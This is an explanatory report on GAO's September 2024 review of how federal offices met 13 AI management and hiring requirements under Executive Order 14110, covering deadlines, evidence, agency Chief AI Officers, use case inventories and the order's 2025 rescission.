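# GAO's September 2024 review of agency compliance with Biden's AI executive order

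## What did the executive order require, and what did GAO check?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US executive branch for Congress. In September 2024 it published a review of how federal offices had carried out one part of Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), President Joe Biden's October 30, 2023, order on artificial intelligence. The review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers 13 requirements on managing AI inside the government and hiring people to work on it. GAO rated all 13 fully implemented.

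The 13 requirements were tasks for a handful of central offices, such as issuing a memo, convening a council or reviewing hiring rules. One required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to federal agencies, to give every agency rules for its own use of AI. OMB did so on March 28, 2024, in memo M-24-10. GAO rated OMB for issuing the memo but did not rate whether agencies followed it. Readers who saw only the headline of Government Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says* (2024) could easily have thought that GAO had rated this too, although the article referred more carefully to "initial" benchmarks.

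President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a GAO survey of federal AI rules.

### The order and the offices that had to carry it out

An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to the government's own departments. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them, but lawyers and courts have long accepted that the President can. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a primer for Congress's research service, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A later President can generally revoke an order without a vote in Congress.

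Biden's EO 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out eight principles. AI should be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers (including patients, passengers and students), protect privacy, manage its own use of AI well, and lead abroad. GAO counted more than 100 requirements for federal agencies under these principles, many with due dates from 30 to 540 days after the order.

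Under a closing clause of the order, no outside party can enforce it in court, so a company or citizen could not sue because an office had missed a deadline. Checking whether the work was getting done fell largely to the White House and to outside reviewers such as GAO. GAO's report notes that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI was doing a similar review using public data.

Much of the order concerned matters outside government. For example, Biden told the Department of Labor to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring with AI. GAO checked only 13 requirements, which came from other sections: section 10.1, on managing the government's own AI; section 10.2, on hiring AI talent; and section 12, which created a White House council to coordinate the rest of the order.

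Apart from OMB, three offices were responsible for most of the work in those sections. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets hiring and pay policy for the federal civil service. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President on science and technology. The General Services Administration (GSA) provides other agencies with shared purchasing and technology services. OMB and OSTP are both part of the Executive Office of the President, which also had duties of its own. The US Digital Service, a team of technologists then inside OMB, had a role in recruitment.

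Section 10.1(b) matters most for understanding GAO's result because it works in two steps. Biden told OMB to issue guidance within 150 days and listed nine things to include in it. Several of the nine were duties that would bind agencies once OMB issued the guidance. Each agency had to designate a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for coordinating its use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks. The larger agencies also had to create an AI governance board, or an equivalent, made up of senior leaders from across the agency to coordinate and govern its AI. Agencies had 60 days from the date of the guidance to do both.

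"Larger" here means the 24 agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, or CFO Act agencies. The list in the U.S. Code includes all 15 cabinet departments and nine other bodies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the Social Security Administration. OPM and GSA are also on the list, so each had government-wide duties as well as an agency's ordinary duties under the memo.

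The Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB chairs, brings together officials from different agencies. It is among GAO's 13 requirements, but the governance boards within individual agencies are not.

Shalanda Young (2024), then OMB's director, took the second step by sending M-24-10 to the heads of executive departments and agencies under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. She cited two acts of Congress and EO 14110 as its basis.

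### How GAO got from more than 100 requirements to 13

GAO checked only the requirements that were due within 150 days of the order (by the end of March 2024), had government-wide implications for AI management or talent, and had a clear deliverable.

OPM's guidance on pay is an example of a requirement that met GAO's criteria for review. Section 10.2(d)(iv) gave OPM 120 days to explain how agencies could use existing pay flexibilities and incentives to attract AI specialists and other key technical staff. The deadline fell in late February 2024, within the review's window, and the guidance was for agencies across the government. Because the guidance was a document, GAO could check whether it existed and what it contained.

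GAO checked only requirements that were due by its cutoff date. One was that Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy convene the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, a group of senior officials who were to speed up and track hiring, within 45 days. The same paragraph of the order gave the task force 180 days to report to the President on its progress and recommend next steps. That deadline fell in late April, about a month too late for GAO's selection. The task force published a report on its progress and recommendations on April 26, 2024, and GAO used it as evidence about recruitment, but none of GAO's 13 ratings covers that report.

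These are the 13, with the deadlines that Biden set:

| Section | Requirement | Responsible office | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1(a) | Convene and chair an interagency council on AI | OMB | 60 |
| 10.1(b) | Issue guidance to agencies on using AI and managing its risks | OMB | 150 |
| 10.1(e) | Issue yearly instructions for AI use case inventories, the agencies' lists of how they use AI | OMB | No date |
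| 10.1(f)(ii) | Issue a framework that moves generative AI up the queue in FedRAMP, the program for authorizing cloud services for government use | GSA | 90 |
| 10.1(g) | Consider giving AI projects priority for money from the Technology Modernization Fund | Technology Modernization Board, with GSA | 30 |
| 10.2(a) | Identify priority areas for AI talent, the types of talent most needed and faster ways to hire | OSTP and OMB | 45 |
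| 10.2(b) | Convene the AI and Technology Talent Task Force | White House deputy chief of staff for policy | 45 |
| 10.2(c) | Develop plans for rapid recruitment and begin to carry them out | US Digital Service, OPM and two GSA fellowship programs | 45 |
| 10.2(d)(i) | Review the need for more flexible hiring and working rules | OPM | 60 |
| 10.2(d)(ii) | Consider authorizing appointments outside the normal competitive process | OPM | 60 |
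| 10.2(d)(iii) | Coordinate a pooled hiring action, in which several agencies recruit together | OPM | 90 |
| 10.2(d)(iv) | Issue guidance on pay incentives for AI staff | OPM | 120 |
| 12(a) | Establish the White House AI Council | Executive Office of the President | No date |

GAO did not apply its tests very strictly. Its table of due dates lists "N/A" for two of the 13 requirements, the inventory instructions and the White House AI Council, and GAO did not explain why it counted them as due by the end of March. The instructions must be issued annually, so one can argue that some version of them was always due. The council is harder to explain. Section 12(a) of the order begins "There is established", which means that Biden created the council by signing the order and left little to implement except holding meetings.

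The test of a clear deliverable is also loose in places, since two of the 13 requirements told an office only to "consider" something. For example, Biden asked the Technology Modernization Board, which evaluates agencies' requests for modernization money, to consider favoring AI projects "as it deems appropriate". The board could have considered the idea, rejected it, and still complied.

The 150-day limit left out several of the harder duties in section 10, including OPM's guidance on how federal employees may use generative AI at work, due at 180 days. The most relevant omission is section 10.1(c), which gave OMB 60 days after issuing its guidance to develop a method for agencies to track their ability to adopt AI, manage its risks and comply with federal AI policy. Of all the duties in section 10.1, this one came closest to assessing how well the agencies themselves were doing, and it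 was not due until the end of May.

Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who signed the review, told a conference in September 2024 that one would expect the White House to put the "low-hanging fruit" first, so the clean result made sense, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. GAO had no recommendations, which he described as rare. His colleague Dave Hinchman said at another event that 150 days is not much time for a large, sprawling agency. Both remarks seem right, so full compliance with these 13 requirements is probably only weak evidence of compliance with the other hundred or so.

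### What counted as evidence, and what the ratings mean

GAO conducted the audit from January to September 2024 under its usual auditing standards. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, started it without a committee request. The U.S. Code allows this, and also provides for GAO to evaluate a government program when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it. Audits started by the Comptroller General are unusual, since GAO says Congress mandates or requests almost all of its work.

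GAO collected documents from the offices under review, such as memorandums, presidential fact sheets and draft guidance on AI inventories, and compared them with the wording of each requirement. It also interviewed officials at the Executive Office of the President, OMB, OPM, OSTP, GSA and the US Digital Service, including an Assistant to the President, OMB's AI policy advisor and GSA's chief data officer. GAO does not list any interviews with people who received the guidance, such as the departments' Chief AI Officers. This is a reasonable way to check, for example, whether OMB issued a memo, because the memo is public, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the memo had changed anything.

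Each requirement could receive one of three ratings:

- **Fully implemented:** the agency provided evidence that fully satisfied the requirement.
- **Partially implemented:** the evidence satisfied some of the requirement, but not all of it.
- **Not implemented:** the agency provided no evidence that satisfied any of it.

GAO judged compliance against the text of the order. If the order required an office to issue guidance on certain subjects, the office earned the full rating by issuing guidance on those subjects, regardless of its quality or whether anyone followed it. The ratings don't measure results, such as how many specialists the government later hired, although GAO reports some hiring figures alongside them.

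The scale also doesn't measure whether agencies met their deadlines. GAO gave the status of each requirement as of June 2024, up to seven months after some of the deadlines, so an office that finished late could still receive the top rating. Some press coverage missed this. FedScoop's *Agencies have cleared AI executive order's talent benchmarks, GAO says* (2024) states in its subheading that all 13 requirements were implemented "by the March deadline", but gives June as the release date of GSA's cloud framework.

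OMB's March 28 memo gave every agency 60 days, until May 27, 2024, to have a Chief AI Officer, and gave CFO Act agencies the same deadline to have a governance board. Both deadlines had passed by June, the date GAO's ratings refer to, so GAO could have asked each agency for proof. It had done similar agency-by-agency work in December 2023, when it examined how agencies were meeting earlier AI requirements, found gaps in their inventories, and made 35 recommendations to 19 of them. For the 2024 review, however, GAO chose requirements due by the end of March, two months before the agencies' deadlines under the memo.

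## Were the 13 requirements met?

GAO rated all 13 requirements fully implemented. By June 2024 the responsible offices had done nearly everything required, most of it on time. The two exceptions were a framework for approving AI cloud services, which GSA issued about five months late, and the instructions for AI use case inventories, which OMB had updated only in draft.

The table below gives exact due dates, counted forward from October 30, 2023, because GAO lists only months.

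| Requirement | Responsible office | Due | What the office did | GAO's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene the Chief AI Officer Council | OMB | Dec. 29, 2023 | Held the first meeting on Dec. 12, 2023 | Fully implemented |
| Convene the AI and Technology Talent Task Force | White House deputy chief of staff for policy | Dec. 14, 2023 | Convened it on Nov. 17, 2023 | Fully implemented |
| Establish the White House AI Council | Executive Office of the President | No date | Biden established it in the order itself, Oct. 30, 2023 | Fully implemented |
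| Issue guidance on agencies' use of AI | OMB | Mar. 28, 2024 | Issued M-24-10 on Mar. 28, 2024 | Fully implemented |
| Issue instructions for AI use case inventories | OMB | No date | Issued instructions in early 2023 and a draft update on Mar. 28, 2024 | Fully implemented |
| Issue a framework for prioritizing AI in FedRAMP | GSA | Jan. 28, 2024 | Issued the final framework on June 27, 2024 | Fully implemented |
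| Issue guidance on pay incentives | OPM | Feb. 27, 2024 | Issued it on Feb. 27, 2024 | Fully implemented |
| Consider giving AI projects priority for modernization money | Technology Modernization Board, with GSA | Nov. 29, 2023 | Discussed it at two meetings in Nov. 2023 | Fully implemented |
| Identify priority areas, types of talent and faster ways to hire | OSTP and OMB | Dec. 14, 2023 | Had the priorities approved by Dec. 12, 2023 | Fully implemented |
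| Review the need for flexible hiring rules | OPM | Dec. 29, 2023 | Granted direct-hire authority on Dec. 29, 2023 | Fully implemented |
| Consider appointments outside the normal competitive process | OPM | Dec. 29, 2023 | Authorized them on Dec. 29, 2023 | Fully implemented |
| Plan rapid recruitment and begin to carry it out | US Digital Service, OPM and two GSA fellowship programs | Dec. 14, 2023 | Made initial plans (no date given); a recruitment web page opened in Oct. 2023 | Fully implemented |
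| Coordinate a pooled hiring action | OPM | Jan. 28, 2024 | Posted a shared data scientist job in Jan. 2024 | Fully implemented |

Three of the 13 requirements were to set up or convene a body, four were to issue a document, and four were to review, consider or identify something. Only the recruitment plans and the pooled hiring action involved starting to recruit people, and Biden didn't set a number of hires for either.

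### Which deadlines did the offices meet?

Eleven of the requirements had deadlines, and the offices met at least seven of those deadlines, according to the dates GAO reports. They met four of the seven on the last permitted day. OMB issued M-24-10 150 days after the order, and OPM issued its pay guidance on day 120. OPM's memo of December 29, 2023 came out on day 60 and covered two requirements, one on flexible hiring rules and one on appointments outside the normal process.

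The Technology Modernization Board's discussions and OPM's pooled hiring were probably on time too, although GAO gives only the month for each. GAO gives no date for the recruitment plans, but cites as evidence a web page that opened in October 2023. Biden signed the order on October 30, so officials must have been building the page before the order took effect.

GSA missed its deadline by a wide margin. Companies wait in a queue for FedRAMP to review the security of their cloud services. Biden wanted GSA to move certain products up the queue, starting with chatbots, tools for writing and debugging code, and image generators. Two days before the deadline, GSA had a draft, FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), marked "pre-decisional". Under the draft, FedRAMP would prioritize only three products of each kind. Their companies would wait less time for a review to begin,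 but the review would take as long as before.

GSA received more than 200 comments on the draft and issued the final version on June 27, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). It opened the first application period the same day, so the delay kept companies from requesting priority until then. GSA finished the framework just in time for GAO's review, which reported the status of the requirements as of June.

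The White House nevertheless announced that agencies had missed no deadlines. On January 29, 2024, when GSA had only the draft framework, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions. In April, two months before the final framework, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due within 150 days on time. In October, *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) made the same claim for the whole first year.

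The order, as published in the Federal Register, required GSA to "develop and issue" the framework and to apply it for at least two years from the date of issue. The January draft was pre-decisional and hardly fits that description, though a generous reader could count it as meeting the deadline. GAO used the June date.

The missed deadline also means FedScoop was wrong to report that all 13 requirements were in place by March. The mistake was easy to make because the opening summary on GAO's website describes 13 things that agencies "should have implemented by March 2024" and then reports that agencies fully carried them out. The June date appears only further down. Government Executive ended its article on GAO's review with the White House's January announcement, without noting that GSA had missed one of the 90-day deadlines.

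Outside researchers could not confirm everything the White House had claimed in January either. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI checked 21 requirements from across the order that were due within 90 days and that the White House had listed as complete (Stanford HAI, 2024). Using public evidence, the researchers confirmed that 11 were fully implemented and eight were in progress, but they found no conclusive evidence for the other two. They counted the hiring surge as in progress because its full scale was unknown.

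GAO gave the recruitment plans its top rating. This conflicts less with Stanford HAI's result than it seems to, because Stanford used "in progress" for anything that needed continuing work, while GAO asked whether the offices had made plans and begun to carry them out. GAO could also question officials and see unpublished documents.

### Where is the evidence thinnest?

GAO's rating for the yearly instructions on AI use case inventories has the weakest support. OMB was also to use these instructions, as appropriate, to make agencies report more about how they manage the risks. GAO cited OMB's instructions from early 2023 and the draft update of March 28, 2024. The 2023 instructions came out months before the order, so they can't have been a response to it, and the update was unfinished, with OMB expecting to complete it by the end of 2024.

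OMB's duty is annual and the year wasn't over, so it would be more accurate to call the requirement not yet due than fully implemented. If GAO had to choose one of its three ratings, "partially implemented" would have fit its definitions better.

For several other requirements, GAO had little evidence beyond statements from the office it was checking. GSA officials told GAO that the Technology Modernization Board had "verbally considered" giving AI projects priority, and GAO cites no minutes or written decision. Their account is credible, though, because the office that manages the Technology Modernization Fund invited agencies to propose AI projects in February 2024, and six had done so by June.

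OPM's review of hiring rules is a similar case. Biden asked for an "evidence-based" review. GAO reports that OPM said it had conducted one, but GAO doesn't describe the evidence OPM considered. GAO could at least point to the memo that OPM issued as a result.

OSTP and OMB also reported on their own work on hiring priorities, saying the offices involved had approved them by December 12, two days before the deadline. They chose three broad areas: using AI in government, building the capacity to regulate it, and strengthening research. GAO checked the more specific list of activities in July 2024. For the types of talent, it relied partly on a list the talent task force published in April.

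GAO's evidence for the Chief AI Officer Council included an invitation to the council's first meeting. The order requires the council to include the heads of the CFO Act agencies and the Director of National Intelligence. GAO repeats OMB's assurance about the CFO Act agencies but doesn't mention the director. This gap is small, but GAO reserved its top rating for evidence that *fully* satisfied the requirement.

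Officials told GAO that the White House AI Council had met about every four to six weeks, and the White House publicly announced the council's January 2024 meeting.

The evidence for M-24-10 is much stronger. The memo is public, so GAO could check it for each of the nine items Biden had required.

### How far had the hiring surge got?

Seven of the 13 requirements concerned what the administration called the AI talent surge. OPM's most useful contribution was probably direct-hire authority. Federal agencies normally have to rate and rank applicants and give preference to veterans. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* explains that an agency using this authority must still advertise the job but can hire any qualified applicant without those steps.

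OPM's December 2023 memo gave all agencies this authority for IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts working on AI. According to GAO, the authority covers grades 9 to 15 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, and lasts through 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. Biden had asked OPM to review jobs at every grade but let it decide where the authority was appropriate.

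The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), an April report to the President, found that about 30 percent of announcements for AI-related jobs since the order had relied on direct hire. The Department of Homeland Security was using it to recruit 50 technologists for a new AI Corps.

With pooled hiring, agencies don't each have to run a separate competition for the same kind of worker. OPM brought together ten experts from nine agencies to agree on what skills a data scientist needs and how to assess them, then posted a single job announcement. Candidates who qualify and agree to share their applications go on a list that other agencies can hire from. The order required OPM only to coordinate the effort, and GAO doesn't report how many people the agencies hired this way.

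All the hiring figures in GAO's review came from the administration. OMB officials told GAO that the recruitment page had directed about 2,300 applications to four technology programs by February 2024. OMB also reported that agencies had hired more than 150 people since the order and that, as of April, the government was on track to hire 94 more by summer. Government Executive wrote as though OMB itself had hired the 150.

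The figures of 150 and 94 also appear in the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's report, and they are rough. Agencies reported their own hires, and the count of "AI and AI-enabling" roles includes lawyers, recruiters and program managers as well as engineers. Of the 94, the report says the technology programs had already hired 22 by the end of March and planned to hire the other 72 from April through August. Adding the agencies' 150 gives at least 172 hires by the end of March and about 244 expected by the end of August.

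AI job applications to the U.S. Digital Service rose 2,325 percent compared with earlier periods, but the agency had made only one AI-related hire by the end of March. Of the 72 people still to come, 52 were for the U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers.

By the end of July the total had passed 200, consistent with that forecast. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* called this nearly halfway to a goal of 500, although it is closer to 40 percent. CDO Magazine's *White House Achieves 200 AI Hires in Push for 500 by 2025* (2024) gave the target date as the end of the next fiscal year, September 2025. In April, however, the task force had written that agencies planned to hire more than 500 additional people by then. If the summer articles described the goal correctly, the White House had begun counting existing hires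 toward the 500, which made the target easier to reach.

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force also reported shortages, which GAO did not mention alongside the hiring figures. Agencies told the task force that they needed more than 350 additional professionals to meet current needs. It also surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and more than half thought their organizations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI, though the sample is too small for the exact share to mean much.

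### Did GAO only check paperwork?

A skeptic could say that GAO audited paperwork rather than results. It gave the offices full marks based on memos, a meeting invitation and a conversation it knew about only from officials. All 13 ratings would have been the same even if every agency had ignored M-24-10 or nobody had taken the data scientist job.

GAO staff did not take the result to mean that the government was ready for AI. Walsh, who signed the review, called it "a good news report", but according to MeriTalk, he said in the same talk that the government still had to set up its infrastructure. His colleague Dave Hinchman had said a few days earlier that not many policies or frameworks were in place.

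GAO's earlier work also gives reason for caution. In the same report that gave the 13 top ratings, GAO noted that by August 2024 agencies had implemented only four of its 35 recommendations from December 2023.

GAO tested what the order's text required, which was mostly documents, meetings and decisions. The 13 requirements set no targets for hires or funded projects, so GAO could not have faulted OPM for recruiting too few data scientists without adding a requirement. Some of the paperwork also had practical effects. Agencies could use the new direct-hire authority only because OPM had granted it, and companies could apply for priority in FedRAMP only once GSA had issued its framework.

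This defense works for most of the ratings, but not for the one on inventory instructions, where the text required more than OMB had finished. It also doesn't cover the conclusions GAO drew from the ratings. GAO wrote that because the offices had made and carried out recruitment plans, the government would probably gain AI experts where it most needed them, faster and with less waste. Government Executive quoted this prediction beneath its headline. GAO had the administration's application and hiring counts but did not measure whether hiring had become faster or more efficient. Walsh was more modest at the conference, where he said the bottom line was that GAO was watching.

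## Did agencies carry out the duties that OMB's memo gave them?

The largest agencies mostly carried out the duties that outsiders could check. By October 20, 2024, all 24 CFO Act agencies had publicly named a Chief AI Officer and posted a plan for complying with M-24-10, and every plan mentioned an AI governance board. Smaller agencies did less, at least in public. Agencies did much worse on AI use case inventories. The main outside study ended before agencies had to apply the memo's safeguards to risky uses of AI.

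### What did each agency have to do, and by when?

Young gave agencies these duties in M-24-10:

| Duty | Who had to do it | Deadline | Due by June 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate a Chief AI Officer | Every agency | May 27, 2024 | Yes |
| Convene an AI governance board | CFO Act agencies | May 27, 2024 | Yes |
| Post a compliance plan, or a statement that the agency does not use and does not expect to use AI covered by the memo | Every agency | Sept. 24, 2024 | No |
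| Post an AI use case inventory | Every agency except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Yearly | OMB's 2024 instructions were still in draft |
| Apply minimum risk management practices, or stop using the AI | Every agency except intelligence agencies | Dec. 1, 2024 | No |
| Post an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies | Mar. 28, 2025 | No |

Only the officers and boards were due in time for GAO's 2024 review to test.

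A CFO Act agency's officer had to be in the Senior Executive Service, the government's top tier of managers, or at an equivalent level. Officers at other agencies had to be at least grade 15, the top grade of the General Schedule. An agency could give the job to an existing official, such as its Chief Information Officer, if that person had "significant expertise in AI".

Young's memo also required each agency's deputy secretary, or an equivalent official, to chair its board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. Neither could delegate the role. The full board had to meet at least twice a year and include officials responsible for areas such as cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budget and legal affairs. An agency could use an existing body if it met these conditions.

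### Did agencies appoint officers and create boards?

The best evidence comes from Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. They used agency websites, AI.gov and search engines to look for information on 266 agencies and bureaus, and interviewed some Chief AI Officers anonymously. They found named Chief AI Officers at 80 of the 266, or 30 percent. Nine of the 11 agencies outside the CFO Act with at least 1,000 employees had named one.

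The 30 percent figure probably understates compliance. Many of the 266 agencies are bureaus inside larger departments, and it was unclear whether each bureau needed its own officer. When Wang and colleagues counted only agencies that are not part of a larger one, the share rose to 76 percent. Some agencies may also have reported their officer's name to OMB, as required, without posting it on a website.

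The officers' qualifications are harder to judge. Seventy-one of the 80 also held another job, and 29 percent of the 80 were Chief Information Officers. Forty-five had identifiable technology experience outside government, but fewer had worked specifically on AI. Only the Justice Department brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. One interviewee thought that even the Chief AI Officer Council knew too little about AI.

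Some agencies may have named an officer on time without meeting the memo's expertise requirement. However, published career histories are imperfect evidence of expertise, and Wang and colleagues left out certificates and informal training.

Some officers defended combining the jobs because an insider already knows the agency's systems and a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated role, partly because answering questions from Congress, auditors and the press takes so much time. Funding was also limited. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that requested funds for these offices in their 2025 budgets asked for $270,000 on average.

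Wang and colleagues collected 42 agency plans and found a reference to a governance body in 37, including 13 from agencies that had no duty to create one. Of the 24 CFO Act agencies, 23 described how their board was organized and 21 described what it should achieve, but only nine explained how it would do so. These are the agencies' own descriptions, and they do not prove that the deputy secretary chaired the board or that it had ever met.

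### What was in the compliance plans?

Nineteen of the 24 CFO Act agencies posted their plans by the September deadline, and the other five did within several weeks. By October 20, six of the 11 other large agencies had posted either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Across all 266 agencies and bureaus, Wang and colleagues found 42 plans and 13 such statements. Another 173 smaller bodies relied on a parent department's plan.

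This was a big improvement. Under a 2019 executive order on AI, only five of 40 agencies had published the plans they owed.

The agencies' plans varied a lot in detail. OMB had given agencies a template. Wang and colleagues reconstructed it from wording that recurred across the plans and turned it into 18 criteria. Thirty-one of the 42 agencies described how they would collect information about AI uses from all their bureaus, but only half described how they would make sure the information was complete. Two-thirds reported barriers to using AI responsibly, such as a lack of money, skilled staff or computing infrastructure. The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement.

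In its plan, the Treasury Department set up four training tracks, for general users, technical experts, purchasing staff and leaders, but it couldn't settle what counts as an AI system. It complained that federal guidance was ambiguous on this point because definitions "continue to change since the publication of M-24-10". An agency that is unsure what counts as AI can't reliably list its uses or decide which ones need safeguards.

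Treasury had also offered the plan as part of its response to an earlier audit. GAO had recommended that Treasury develop a plan to either bring each of its AI applications into line with a 2020 executive order or retire it. In June 2024, Treasury replied that it would publish an AI implementation plan by M-24-10's deadline. A training program and a complaint about definitions would not satisfy that recommendation, because it concerned individual applications.

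Agencies also approached generative AI differently. The Social Security Administration blocked most employees from outside generative AI services to protect sensitive data, while the State Department allowed generative AI but required a person to review everything it produced. Only nine of the 42 agencies explained in detail how they were implementing such safeguards.

Wang and colleagues worried that short deadlines and a focus on risk rules would encourage "compliance theater", in which agencies formally follow the rules without providing real leadership on AI. They acknowledged that they could measure only formal compliance, so their data can't show how common compliance theater was.

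### Why was GAO's earlier audit so much less favorable?

GAO's December 2023 audit covered 23 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, leaving out the Defense Department because GAO had recently reported on it separately. Twenty agencies reported 1,241 current and planned AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Of these, 228 were in operation, and agencies did not report the stage of development for 346.

Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. Thirteen agencies left out required information, and nine included a total of 277 research projects that the instructions excluded. The State Department listed 15 uses that it later decided were not AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the permitted answers fit.

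Of GAO's 35 recommendations, 15 were to fix an inventory. Agencies had implemented four of the 35 by August 2024, none of which concerned an inventory. According to GAO's status notes, two of the four were for OPM to list the government's staff rotation programs and recommend how to use them to build AI expertise, and one was for the Transportation Department to plan how it would regulate AI. The fourth was for OMB to publish a roadmap for its AI guidance, and GAO decided that the list of deadlines in Biden's order had already done this.

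The number of implemented recommendations was still four in July 2025, when GAO reported that 16 of the 19 agencies with recommendations had not implemented any. GAO's web page for the audit lists 31 as open, but its newest status note is from August 2024, so some agencies may have made progress that it doesn't show. For example, GAO kept one recommendation open because OMB had not provided a template for compliance plans as of May 2024, but agencies were clearly using one by September.

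The poor results in 2023 are consistent with the 13 good ratings in 2024 because GAO mostly tested different duties. In 2023 it checked individual agencies against older requirements, including a 2020 executive order and the AI in Government Act of 2020, and in 2024 it checked central offices against Biden's order.

GAO gave OMB a top rating for M-24-10 in the 2024 review, but only partial credit when GAO followed up on the earlier audit, because the 2020 act also required the template.

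The two reviews conflict somewhat on inventories. GAO accepted OMB's draft instructions as full implementation, but Treasury told GAO in June 2024 that it would bring its inventory into compliance once OMB published the final version. The lack of final instructions was therefore delaying at least one of the corrections GAO had requested.

### How did the Small Business Administration miss its inventories?

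The Small Business Administration (SBA), a CFO Act agency that provides small businesses with advice and capital, told GAO for the 2023 audit that it had no AI uses. GAO recorded this and made no recommendations to SBA. As a result, SBA looked better in the audit than 15 agencies that had submitted flawed inventories.

SBA's answer was wrong. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, found that SBA had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. Officials said they missed the tool because they had not asked anyone outside the Chief Information Officer's office about AI.

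In 2024 SBA introduced a form for collecting AI uses from across the agency, and its internal list contained 21. SBA said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December 2024, but it did not publish one that year. Officials could not tell GAO why, or say whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

SBA nevertheless did well on the measures in the Stanford study. It had named a Chief AI Officer and posted its compliance plan, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), which mentioned a governance board. An agency could therefore have the required official, board and plan and still fail to publish a list it had already made.

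SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 to review them under new executive orders. It published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, after missing a late January deadline. The inventory lists seven uses, which officials said were all in early development.

FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reported that SBA had taken until that spring to "comply with the law". GAO said more mildly that SBA had "not consistently met" the requirements. Agencies have to publish inventories only "to the extent practicable", which hardly excuses SBA because it had a finished list and no explanation for withholding it. GAO recommended that SBA write down who is responsible for the inventory and how to produce it. SBA agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

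### Did agencies apply the safeguards?

The minimum practices were the part of M-24-10 most likely to affect the public. They covered rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to:

- assess its expected benefits, its risks and the quality of its data;
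- test it in conditions close to those of real use;
- have someone who was not directly involved in developing it review the results.

The agency then had to monitor the system, have people review it at least once a year, and reduce any new risks. Young told agencies not to use the AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

Agencies that could not meet the December 1, 2024, deadline had two main options, one of which was to ask OMB before October 15 for an extension of up to one year for a particular use. They had to explain why they could not comply in time, what they were doing about the risks meanwhile, and how they would eventually comply. OMB would not renew an extension.

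The agency's Chief AI Officer could instead waive a practice for a particular system, which is one reason the officers' expertise matters. The officer first had to find, in a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer did not need OMB's approval but had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Agencies also had to publish a summary of their waivers where the law allowed.

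Wang and colleagues stopped collecting data six weeks before the December deadline, so they could report only what agencies planned to do. Stanford HAI last updated the status of requirements in its public tracker of the whole order even earlier, on June 18, 2024, and abandoned the tracker after Trump rescinded the order. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) had introduced the tracker as covering 150 requirements. After 90 days, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) credited the government with swift progress and greater openness.

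The number of AI uses that agencies reported grew quickly in the 2024 inventories. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. FedScoop reported about 3,600 uses across the government in 2025, up 70 percent in a year, which implies roughly 2,100 in 2024. Agencies also had to identify which 2024 uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting and describe how they were managing the risks, but these totals don't show how many of those uses met the minimum practices.

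Trump rescinded Biden's order only 50 days after the original deadline for agencies passed. OMB's replacement memo, M-25-21, later gave agencies until April 2026 to apply a revised set of practices.

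## What did the 2025 rescission end, and what survived it?

Most of the system for managing the government's own AI survived when President Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025. Agencies still need Chief AI Officers, inventories, compliance plans and safeguards, and the largest still need governance boards. These duties now come from M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025 to replace M-24-10. The White House AI Council probably ended, and it is unclear what happened to most of the hiring measures.

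### How did Trump undo the order and the memo?

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, EO 14110. In it, Trump criticized Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate, but gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

Revoking an order does not automatically undo what officials have already done under it. M-24-10 was a separate document and rested partly on acts of Congress. Trump therefore told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review all actions taken under the revoked orders and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

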